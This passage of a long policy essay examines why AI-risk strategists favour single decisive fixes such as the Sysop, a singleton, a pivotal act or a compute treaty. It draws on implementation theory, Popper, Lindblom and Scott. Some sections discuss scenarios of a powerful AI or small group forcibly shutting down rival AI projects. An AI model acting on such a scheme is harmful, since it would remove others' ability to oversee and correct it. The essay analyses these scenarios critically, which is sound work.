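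An opponent replied that such rules are too general to settle the question. If AI is the exception, people who trusted a rule about complex systems would have no warning and would die. On this view, predicting what AI will do requires studying computer science and how engineers build the systems, since AGI would be new in world history. Someone else in the discussion added that many plans sound helpful but would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them.

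The opponent is right that a rule with exceptions cannot settle an exceptional case, but past experience still gives a starting estimate. Suppose only 1 in 50 crises that prompt calls for drastic action really needs it. If the evidence about AI is ten times as likely in a genuine exception as in a false alarm, the odds rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a chance of about 17%. That might justify preparing for drastic action, but probably not taking an action that is itself very dangerous.

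If small steps cannot make AI safe, some decisive change may be necessary, but it does not follow that a pivotal act, a compute treaty or any other particular measure would work. Like the United States, the Soviet Union set out to land people on the moon, but its N1 rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972. One could say that the Soviet commitment was too small, but one could say that of almost any scheme that fails.

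## Why strategists keep returning to single fixes

The case for decisive action doesn't establish which action to take. People around Yudkowsky have proposed one decisive scheme after another since 2001, perhaps only partly because of the danger they see in AI. Strategists could also favor single fixes because of engineers' habits, the search for money and allies, and the customs of a small community, though there is little evidence for some of these causes.

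### From the Sysop to the treaty

In 2001 Yudkowsky described a "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operators of early online services. A friendly superintelligence would become a kind of operating system for the solar system. Everyone alive could claim an equal share of it and do almost anything with that share, but the Sysop would block any attempt to attack or torture someone. Yudkowsky doubted that a world of many independent superintelligences could last. He compared it to turning over cards from a deck. Most of the AIs might be good, but sooner or later an aggressor would turn up and swallow everyone without perfect defences.

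In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned to what such an AI should want. He proposed that it work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wanted to be, then act where those wishes agreed. He meant this only as a starting point, which the AI could replace with something people would like better. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would shut down safely. He added a note that the essay had become obsolete within two days.

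In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) generalised the idea. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, an AI or even a moral code that everybody enforces. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, but he was analysing the possibility, not offering a plan. He warned that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation, because people would have no better-run rival to flee to or imitate. Bostrom (1998) had already discussed the idea on a mailing list before the Sysop was proposed.

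The pivotal act and the compute treaty came later.

| Scheme and date of main text | Who would act | What it would settle | Room for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop, 2001 | A friendly superintelligence | War, abuse and scarcity | The AI could choose another arrangement |
| Extrapolated volition, 2004 | An AI guided by humanity's wishes | What a superintelligence should aim for | The AI could rewrite the procedure or shut down |
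| Singleton, 2005 | A government, an AI or a shared code | Global coordination problems | Depends on the singleton |
| Pivotal act, 2022 | A small group with a powerful AI | Rival AI projects | Little, for everyone outside the group |
| Compute treaty, 2025 | The United States and China, then others | Superintelligence, for the time being | Members could change the limits or leave |

The worry behind single fixes has hardly changed. In 2001 it was that one aggressive superintelligence among many could cause a disaster, and in 2022 it was that one careless laboratory could. In both cases, somebody has to be able to stop everyone else. The proposed fixes have become more modest, aiming to prevent a disastrous future rather than arrange a good one. They have also shifted the power to act from an AI to a small group and then to governments.

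Yudkowsky's view of governments changed the most. In 2001 he thought a worldwide decision not to build AI was impossible, and he challenged its supporters to rid the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test. He made much the same challenge to Critch in 2022, using gain-of-function research as the test. But in *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

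Five schemes are a small sample, and Yudkowsky wrote three of them. They may show only that one influential thinker has held on to one belief. Other researchers have worked on smaller problems for years. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much technical work to an agenda of five problems, such as reward hacking and safe exploration, none of which anyone expected to solve AI safety on its own.

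### Engineers and the technological fix

Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre. In *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), the historian Sean Johnston writes that Weinberg coined the term *technological fix* in 1965. A technological fix uses technology to get round a social problem without first changing how people behave.

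In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that technological fixes are attractive because they require far fewer decisions than social ones. To solve a social problem, a government has to persuade a great many people to act differently. But once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg's favourite new example was the intrauterine device (IUD), a "one-shot method" that a woman has to accept only once, whereas the pill requires her to stay motivated every day.

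A pivotal act follows the same logic. Its supporters doubt that anyone can persuade every AI developer to be careful, so they propose one engineering project that would make persuasion unnecessary. The treaty fits this pattern less well because governments would have to agree to it and keep obeying it, though it still depends on the technical fact that very few companies can make the chips.

Weinberg's own interests may have encouraged his enthusiasm. He ran a large laboratory and ended his lecture by asking the government to put its laboratories to work on social problems. He also adjusted his message to his audience. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, found that Weinberg was cautious when writing for social scientists and optimistic when addressing engineering graduates.

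However, an engineering background alone does not explain support for pivotal acts. The eight members of DeepMind's alignment team were also technical researchers, and one of the claims they rejected most firmly was that a pivotal act is necessary.

Weinberg conceded most of his critics' points, including that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one problem with another. He thought their greatest benefit might be to buy time. His examples support this. Indian clinics fitted about 900,000 IUDs in 1966–67, but the number roughly halved within two years as women reported bleeding and pain. He also expected huge nuclear desalination plants on dry coasts within 10 to 20 years, but most were never built.

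The writer Evgeny Morozov made a related criticism in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He used *solutionism* to mean the habit of recasting a complicated social situation as a neat problem with a computable answer, before anyone has asked whether it is the right problem. Treating job loss purely as missing income, which a government can replace with payments, is a fair example. Yudkowsky fits the description poorly, since he has spent much of his career arguing that alignment is harder than other people think. Morozov argued from examples, mostly of technology companies and their admirers, so his book is not evidence of how common the habit is among people who plan for AI.

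### The wish to remove a risk completely

Psychologists have experimental evidence for another cause, *zero-risk bias*, which is a preference for eliminating one risk entirely over reducing total risk by more. In 1993, Jonathan Baron and colleagues asked people to rank plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cancer cases a year and the other four. Two plans prevented six cases in total. A third prevented only five but eliminated the risk at one site, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

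Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation in 2001 for why people wanted to ban AI. Suppose one plan has a 5% chance of eliminating the risk of a catastrophe but otherwise leaves it at 90%, while another plan is certain to leave it at 20%. The total risk under the first plan is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, more than four times the risk under the second. He thought people who find any such risk unacceptable might still choose the first plan.

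A pivotal act or a permanent ban is meant to end a danger, whereas most layered measures are meant only to reduce it, so the bias should favour single fixes. But Baron's respondents were judging waste sites, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI strategists, who may be more used to comparing probabilities.

### Solutions waiting for a problem

Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen argued in 1972 that organisations often have a solution before they have a problem to apply it to. They based their *garbage-can model* partly on how universities make decisions. In the model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice arrive separately, and people with a favourite solution look for a problem to attach it to. In their computer simulation, organisations often made a choice without solving the problems they faced.

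Weinberg had noticed the same thing. He doubted that people would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available as a neat answer.

Universal basic income is a good test case because related proposals are much older than AI. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed giving everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, to compensate for the loss of common land. Milton Friedman suggested a negative income tax in 1962, partly to replace a complicated set of welfare programmes. In 1964, when American unemployment was above 5%, a group of activists and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling, told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, and that everyone should have a right to an income. By 1969 unemployment had fallen to about 3.5%, and Nixon proposed an income guarantee as welfare reform.

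This history fits the garbage-can model, since the payment stayed broadly the same while the problem changed, but a useful general tool would have much the same history. Doctors prescribe aspirin for headaches, fevers and heart disease because it helps with all three.

The two explanations differ on whether advocates change the design when the problem changes. Altman, for example, has shifted from fixed cash payments to collective ownership, which suggests that at least some people in the AI industry are fitting the policy to the problem.

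The model explains pivotal acts badly, because Yudkowsky developed the idea specifically for AI. It partly explains the treaty, whose inspections resemble those in nuclear agreements but whose limits on training runs had to be worked out from scratch.

### Promises, money and allies

Sociologists such as Harro van Lente study how expectations shape technology before anyone knows whether it will work. A bold promise attracts money and allies. Once enough people accept it, they treat the steps towards it as requirements. Competitors who doubt the promise may still follow for fear of being left behind. Moore's law, the usual example, began as a forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers then planned their research to meet it.

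This helps explain why AI executives talk about basic income. A company that tells investors it will automate most work also needs something to tell workers, and promising them a future income costs nothing today. Altman went further and helped pay for a trial.

Money has also shaped the AI safety community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt. But funding does not obviously favour single fixes. A group planning a pivotal act has good reason to keep quiet, which makes fundraising difficult. AI companies have far more money, and they benefit from promising that layers of safeguards will let them carry on safely. The research on expectations better explains why people exaggerate than why they would choose one big measure over many small ones.

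### Simple demands

Strategists also have a good reason to prefer a simple demand. People who cannot negotiate every detail can still coordinate on an option that stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

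Political movements face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the early 1980s, the American campaign for a nuclear freeze asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people joined its rally in New York in June 1982, and that November the freeze won in eight of the nine states that voted on it. Few of the marchers would have turned out for a technical demand such as a particular limit on warheads per missile.

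In a similar example from AI, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement in May 2023. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with the same wording, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

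But the statement named no measure, so it committed its signatories to very little. None of those three executives had signed the six-month pause letter two months earlier. The freeze campaign also failed to achieve its demand, though public pressure may have helped later arms talks.

A measure's simplicity is a reason to campaign for it, but not evidence that it would work. A movement can use a short demand in public and leave the details to a longer document, as supporters of a ban on superintelligence can do with the fifteen articles of the MIRI draft. The risk is that campaigners come to believe the short demand is a complete plan.

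### The culture of AI safety

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas, looking at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community, whose moral convictions and factual claims reinforce each other.

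*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the same study describes close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which create a risk of intellectual monoculture. A newcomer to such a community could easily learn the phrase "pivotal act" before meeting anyone who doubts that one is needed.

Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether this culture leads people to favour single fixes. Their paper appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry, which Tech Policy Press discusses in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Their description could still be accurate, but it would be more convincing with a comparison group, since other technical communities also have forums and jargon.

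*Mind the Gap!* covers 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within either AI safety or AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination. About 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. The least worried experts tended to know least about such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

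Members of the AI safety community have criticised it themselves. When 17 specialists were interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the mistakes they commonly named included too much theoretical argument, insularity and past neglect of policy. Some also named advocacy of an unhelpful pause. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that by building their own intellectual community outside universities, researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

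However, members of the community define their field differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, identify one tendency to define it by catastrophic risks from future systems and another to treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers normally use layers of protection, so a newcomer to the field can find layered approaches as well as single fixes. The studies provide much better evidence that the community is close-knit than that this closeness leads some members to want a single fix.

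### When technological fixes work

Some technological fixes work very well. In *Nature* in December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Vaccines succeed even in badly run health systems, while a century of research on reading has not produced a method that works reliably everywhere. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists the rules they drew from the comparison:

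1. The technology itself must largely contain the cause and effect that connect the problem to the solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

A vaccine meets all three rules. It produces immunity in almost anyone who receives it, doctors can count the cases it prevents, and researchers have been improving the basic technique for more than two centuries. The table applies the same rules to the three proposals for AI.

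| Rule | Pivotal act | Compute treaty | Universal basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains cause and effect | Partly: without chips there is no training, until factories replace them | Partly: better algorithms weaken the limits | Yes for income, no for status or purpose |
| Clear criteria for success | No: nobody would see the catastrophe it prevented | Partly: inspectors can check compliance but not the danger avoided | Mostly: poverty is measurable, though effects on work are disputed |
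| Existing technical core | No | Partly: export controls and inspections exist, proven alignment methods do not | Yes: governments already pay pensions to millions |

Basic income does best, as long as its advocates claim only that it replaces lost income. The treaty has trouble with the second rule because, if it worked perfectly, nothing terrible would happen, and people who had doubted the danger would take that as proof they were right. The pivotal act does worst, mainly because it needs a powerful and reliable AI that nobody has built.

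A measure that fails the rules may still work. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports the experts' advice to expect success in such cases only in the long term and with a significant chance of failure. For anyone who thinks superintelligence may arrive in 2027, that nearly amounts to advice against the measure. Many layered measures would also do poorly against the rules, since it is just as hard to count the disasters that a safety test prevented.

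The rules are also rough. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote them for research programmes, and neither a treaty nor a cash payment is a technology in the ordinary sense. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat them as a broad heuristic for screening technologies within a longer process of choosing a policy. When Sarewitz and Nelson applied the rules to climate change, they favoured research on removing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar panels have since become about 90% cheaper, while air capture is still a tiny industry.

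### Whether an explanation is a refutation

None of these causes shows that a single fix is a mistake, since people also believe true things out of habit and ambition. Yudkowsky made the general point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he wrote that every moral statement has a physical explanation in somebody's brain and is no less valid for it.

Explaining why people hold a belief affects how much weight to give the fact that they hold it. Suppose strategists would have a 90% chance of proposing single fixes if AI required one and, because of the habits and incentives described above, an 80% chance if it did not. Seeing such proposals should then multiply the odds that AI requires one by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who has not studied the arguments should therefore infer very little from the number of proposals, while someone who has can judge the claims about chips, algorithms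 and alignment directly.

The same reasoning applies to people who prefer layered measures. AI companies earn money under those measures and would lose a great deal under a ban. Civil servants and safety researchers may like gradual programmes because they know how to run them.

These explanations help by suggesting which mistakes to look for. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that frightened people call for a ban because they need to do something and cannot bear to accept any risk, and predicted that they would therefore not plan for the ban failing. It is fair to ask supporters of the compute treaty, including Yudkowsky himself, whether they have planned for its failure, and they can answer by describing what they would do if China refused to join. But his account of their emotions would not help anyone work out whether inspectors could find 1,000 hidden chips.

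## How long chains of agreement wear a plan down

A measure that would work if carried out can still fail because too many people have to agree along the way. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973) studies a jobs programme in Oakland, California, that went wrong in this way. Its argument is a serious problem for a compute treaty, though it applies differently when people can try again after a refusal.

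### The Oakland jobs programme

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, announced a plan to create 3,000 jobs in Oakland. It had $23 million for the plan and wanted the jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. One project was an aircraft maintenance hangar. The EDA would pay the Port of Oakland to build it, the port would lease it to World Airways, and the airline would hire local people.

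O'Toole (2011) points out in *The EDA in Oakland* that the plan started with money, willing local partners and little open conflict. But the airline refused any contract that would let the EDA reclaim funds if hiring fell short, and promised only to supply a hiring plan. A training scheme needed approval from the airline, the EDA, two federal departments and a state agency. After nearly two years of reviews, one of the federal departments vetoed the scheme.

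In 1968 the port reported that the hangar would cost almost $5 million more than expected and asked the EDA to pay. The EDA tried to get firmer hiring promises in return, then turned the port down in early 1969. Around the same time, the airline replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. Nobody hired architects to design the hangar until mid-1971. By then the programme had produced perhaps 100 jobs, few of which had gone to the long-term unemployed.

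Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports that Oakland's mayor disputed this verdict in a letter to the *New York Times*. The mayor cited the port's estimate that a new marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. Miernyk could not settle the matter because the official employment figures covered the whole San Francisco area. The two sides may also have been counting different things, since a job at the terminal did not necessarily go to someone who had been unemployed for years.

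Miernyk adds that the EDA had chosen a very difficult target. Many of the young people it wanted to help had left school without basic skills, so they needed training before new jobs could help them. The projects also had to be financially sound and stimulate growth. Each extra goal meant the EDA needed the consent of more organisations. Its staff in Washington also did not share the Oakland team's sense of urgency.

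### Thirty decisions and seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points at which somebody had to make a decision before the programme could continue. Several participants had to agree at many of these points, which brought the total to 70 separate agreements.

If each agreement has the same chance *p* of going through, the agreements are independent, and the plan needs all *n* of them, its chance of success is

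*p*ⁿ

If a plan needs 70 agreements and each has a 99% chance of being reached, the plan has a 49% chance of succeeding. At 95%, which most officials would consider very good odds for a single agreement, the plan's chance falls to about 3%. Even a plan that needs only 14 agreements at 95% each has a less than even chance of succeeding.

This calculation shows how a plan can fail without a powerful opponent. The people in Oakland mostly supported the programme, but each had other duties, budgets and deadlines, and each could delay it.

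The formula also seems too pessimistic. Governments run pension systems and build motorways, but if the formula described government accurately, hardly any large programme would succeed, and the book's subtitle does include the phrase "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All". *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out a policy. O'Toole notes that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story afterwards; one failed programme cannot show how often programmes fail.

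### Second attempts

Elinor Bowen argued in the *Journal of Public Policy* in 1982 that Pressman and Wildavsky's formula treats each refusal as final, when officials can revise a proposal and ask again. If each attempt at an agreement has a 95% chance of success, the first attempt and one retry both fail only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Allowing one retry per agreement raises the chance of getting any one agreement to 99.75%, and the chance of getting all 70 from 3% to 84%.

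| Chance of each agreement | Agreements needed to bring success below half | All 70, one attempt each | All 70, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 14 | 3% | 84% |
| 90% | 7 | 0.06% | 49% |
| 80% | 4 | Below 0.001% | 6% |

Bowen also suggested that officials bundle several agreements into one package, so that fewer separate decisions can go wrong. Ten packages of seven agreements, each package with an 80% chance, would give the Oakland plan an 11% chance of success instead of 3%. But bundling can also lower the odds, because anyone who dislikes one part has a reason to reject the whole package. In this example, it helps only if each package has a better than 70% chance, since seven separate agreements at 95% each already have about a 70% chance of all succeeding.

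Early successes can also make later ones more likely. Suppose the first agreement has a 5% chance of failing and each success cuts the risk for the next one by a tenth. There is then about a 60% chance that all 70 succeed, even without retries.

Finally, officials can drop some of their goals so that the plan needs fewer agreements. If each agreement has a 95% chance of being reached, cutting the number from 70 to 35 would raise the chance of reaching them all from 3% to 17%. In Oakland, however, the easiest goal to drop would have been the hiring requirement, which was the reason for the programme.

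In these examples, allowing one retry at each step helps far more than halving the number of steps. Without retries, a plan could match the 84% only if it needed no more than three agreements. Supporters of a pivotal act could cite Oakland, because a small group acting alone needs few people's consent. But the group still has to get every technical step right, and it may have only one attempt. With a 95% chance at each step, seven steps without retries succeed 70% of the time, which is less often than 70 steps with one retry each.

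### A compute treaty as a chain

A compute treaty would need much more agreement than a pivotal act. The table simplifies the treaty to seven steps, mostly based on the MIRI draft. That draft has no end date, so the renewal step applies only to shorter agreements, such as the one Finke recommends.

| Step | What has to happen | Can members try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The United States and China accept a text | Yes |
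| Ratification | Each country approves it at home | Yes |
| Chip inventory | Both sides accept that the count is complete | Partly: inspectors can search again, unless someone has already used the hidden chips |
| Inspection | Inspectors reach a suspected site in time | Partly: evidence may be gone by the next visit |
| Funding | The Executive Council adopts a budget by consensus | Yes |
| Enforcement | Members stop a banned project | Only while it is far from superintelligence |
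| Renewal | Members extend the treaty before it expires | Yes, if they start early enough |

Arms control history gives some hope that rival countries can eventually sign a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, as Scher and colleagues note. The precedent for ratification is less encouraging. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 and had still not approved it 25 years later, although it could have voted again.

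The chip inventory would be difficult. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume the other is hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would not be enough. Both governments would have to trust the results of a search that neither fully controlled.

Suppose members get one retry at signature, ratification, funding and renewal, but none at the other three steps. This is a pessimistic assumption, since a failed inspection will not always be fatal. The chance that the treaty gets through all seven steps is then

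*p*³ × (1 − (1 − *p*)²)⁴

The first part covers the three steps with a single attempt, and the second covers the four with a retry.

| Chance at each step | No retries | Retry at four steps | Retry at all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 70% | 85% | 98% |
| 90% | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| 80% | 21% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 4% | 13% |

These figures illustrate how the chain works and do not forecast a real treaty's chances. Nobody knows the probabilities, and they would differ from step to step. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, so the chance of signature is currently very low, and trying again a month later would hardly raise it.

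The calculation suggests that negotiators should concentrate on the three steps that have to work the first time. If each step has a 90% chance of success, unlimited retries at the four easier steps would still leave the plan with at most a 73% chance. A better way of finding hidden chips would therefore help more than another round of budget talks.

The plan also needs more than seven steps. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement, like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Funding and inspection would also require repeated agreement for as long as the treaty lasted. If the council had to agree on a budget every year for 30 years, with a 99% chance each time, its chance of never failing would be only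 74%. With one retry a year, that chance would be 99.7%.

### What happens when nobody agrees

Some disagreements would not harm the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, an American or Chinese inspector can block a large training run by refusing to approve it. If the Executive Council cannot agree to raise a compute limit, the old limit stays. Steps like these should not count as links in the chain, because a failure to agree leaves the restrictions in place.

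A challenge inspection is different, because a veto protects whoever is under suspicion. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. A compute treaty could copy this rule so that inspectors would not need the council's consent, but they would still need the suspected country to let them in. The United States and China might also refuse to sign a treaty that gave up their veto. No member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, so little is known about how it works in a serious dispute.

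### Steps that depend on each other

The formula assumes that each agreement is independent of the others. In practice, a government that fears superintelligence enough to ratify a treaty will probably also pay for inspectors, while a reluctant government may obstruct every step.

Suppose governments are equally likely to be committed or half-hearted. Each step has a 99% chance of success if they are committed and an 81% chance if they are half-hearted. Without retries, the treaty gets through all seven steps 58% of the time, compared with 48% if the steps were independent and each had the average 90% chance. With one retry allowed at each step, it succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 93% if all attempts were independent. Because every step depends on the same level of commitment, a long chain is more likely to succeed without retries, but retries help less, since a half-hearted government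 is more likely to refuse again for the same reason.

Nixon's income guarantee failed in the Senate a second time over much the same disagreements. A second attempt helps most when something has changed since the first, such as the proposal, the people deciding or the evidence of danger.

Alexander adds that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on each other. The airline in Oakland could threaten to leave, but the EDA had little leverage over it once the contract was signed. A compute treaty could give both sides more to lose, for example by making access to shared computing clusters conditional on continued compliance.

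### How long a retry takes

Every retry also takes time. The Oakland programme could, in principle, survive years of delay because an empty site was no more dangerous in 1971 than in 1966. Negotiators of a compute treaty may not have years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If that forecast is right, a rejected treaty might get only one more vote before its limits were out of date.

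After the treaty took effect, the number of chances other governments had to stop a violator would depend partly on how quickly that country could build superintelligence. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their AI chips, subject to inspection, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave others little time to respond. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Other governments could then try diplomacy, wait for sanctions to work, and try something else if those failed. But the United States and China would first have to agree to scrap some of their most valuable technology, which would make the treaty much harder to sign.

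## What happens to plans that cannot be corrected

A plan can win every vote it needs and still fail because its makers were wrong about what it would do. If they find out early, they may be able to change it. Several twentieth-century writers argued that the makers of very large plans are nearly always wrong about something important, and that such plans are the hardest to change.

### Popper on changing everything at once

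The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes two works on politics in which the philosopher argued that nobody can predict the long-term course of a society, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. A compute treaty has this problem, since the right limit depends on algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

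In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper compared two kinds of reformer. A *utopian engineer* starts from a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match it. A *piecemeal engineer* looks for the worst evils and tackles them one at a time, for example with unemployment insurance. A piecemeal reform that goes wrong does limited damage, and people can adjust it.

Popper also thought that reformers who changed everything at once would learn little from the result. Suppose a government introduces ten reforms in the same year and unemployment rises by two percentage points. All ten may have contributed, or one may have added five points while the others together took off three. The government cannot work out ten separate effects from one result, even if the reforms do not influence each other. If they do, any of the 1,013 combinations of two or more reforms (2¹⁰ −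 11) might have an extra effect.

The difficulty comes more from having nothing to compare the result with than from the number of reforms. Researchers can test several measures at once by trying different combinations in many towns. But there is only one world, so if AI progress slowed under a compute treaty, it would be hard to tell whether the chip limits, the research ban or a fall in investment had caused it. Scher and colleagues' plan to begin with transparency measures would help a little, because governments could learn something from each stage.

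Popper expected utopian plans to lead to dictatorship. Rebuilding a society hurts many people, so planners have to ignore complaints, which are one of the main ways they could learn about their mistakes. Even a well-meaning dictator would struggle to find out whether a policy was working, because people would be afraid to say it wasn't. A small group that had shut down everyone else's AI projects by force might have the same trouble.

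He thought piecemeal reforms could be bold, but that reformers should attempt complicated changes only after gaining experience with simpler ones.

### Lindblom's limited comparisons

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought that even ordinary policy was too complicated to plan thoroughly. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he described the method that textbooks recommended to officials:

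1. List every value at stake and decide how much each one matters.
2. List every possible policy.
3. Work out all the important consequences of each policy.
4. Choose the policy that serves the values best.

His example was an official responsible for controlling inflation. The official would have to weigh stable prices against full employment, company profits and people's savings, then compare every policy from strict central planning to no price controls. Nobody has enough time or knowledge for this. A policy with only ten parts, and three possible settings for each, has 59,049 possible versions (3¹⁰). Officials can't even list all the values, because citizens disagree about them and often find out what they want only by comparing particular policies.

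Lindblom said that officials mostly use *successive limited comparisons* instead. They consider a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, compare only the differences, choose one, and later repeat the process.

According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a good policy in the textbook method is the best way to reach an agreed goal, while in Lindblom's method it is one that people can agree on even if their goals differ. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance, which liberals supported to strengthen welfare and conservatives supported to reduce union demands for private pensions. Similarly, someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who fears China's army might both vote to track AI chips.

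Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), a blog post about American military purchasing, quotes Lindblom's four reasons small steps avoid lasting mistakes. Officials have seen what similar steps did. They don't have to make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because no single step has to settle the problem. Each new step lets them test their earlier predictions. They can often correct an error sooner than if they took large steps years apart.

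Lindblom's method has a weakness when the danger is new. He accepted that limited comparisons leave out important outcomes, policies and values, and he relied on later steps to correct for those omissions. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, and if Yudkowsky is right that alignment has to work on the first critical try, there would be no later step in which to correct a mistake.

Officials may also be unable to correct a plan that looks adjustable on paper. Acquisition Talk criticizes the US Defense Department for demanding fixed requirements and lifetime cost estimates before full development of a weapon begins. Reopening a decision then makes the department's leaders look incompetent, so they rarely do it. The blog doubts that those leaders would have gone ahead with the F-35 fighter in 2001 had they known how the programme would turn out.

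More than half a century after Lindblom's article, Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concluded that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis had held up well. His full method had almost disappeared as a distinct approach, but its main parts were thriving in fields such as computer science, where programs look for improvements close to the current solution. Such a program can get stuck on one solution when a much better one is nearby, because every small change it could make leads to a worse result. Goals with a threshold cause the same problem for a government that takes only small steps.

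### Four conditions for disaster

Popper and Lindblom argued mostly from what planners can know. James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), studied large schemes that states had actually carried out. He concluded that the worst disasters needed four conditions together:

1. Officials simplify nature and society into something they can count and control, for example with maps, surnames and registers. Scott calls this *legibility*.
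2. The planners are *high modernists*, who are overconfident that science can redesign society and pay little attention to what local people know.
3. An authoritarian state is willing to use force to carry out the design.
4. The rest of society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or colonial rule.

Legibility by itself is normal, since no government could collect taxes or vaccinate children without records. Elected governments also have overconfident planners, but voters, courts and newspapers have a chance to stop them before the damage is complete.

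One of Scott's cases is Tanzania, where most farmers lived in scattered homesteads. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to move into *ujamaa* (Swahili for "familyhood") villages, where they would farm together and the government would provide schools, clinics and clean water. At first Nyerere said that nobody should be forced to move. Farmers in the Ruvuma region had already set up more than a dozen such villages themselves, but the ruling party disbanded their association in 1969.

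By 1973 only about 2 million people, or 15% of the population, lived in ujamaa villages, and Nyerere made moving compulsory. Over the next three years, officials moved at least 5 million people. In some places they burned houses so the owners could not go back. They put many villages beside roads, where officials could reach them easily but which were often far from water and firewood. According to Scott, roughly 60% of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming. Many farmers had to walk long distances to usable fields, and what they knew about their old soil no longer helped much.

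By the late 1970s the government counted about 13 million people in more than 7,000 villages. That count made the campaign look like a great success, but many of those people had already been living in places that officials later registered as villages.

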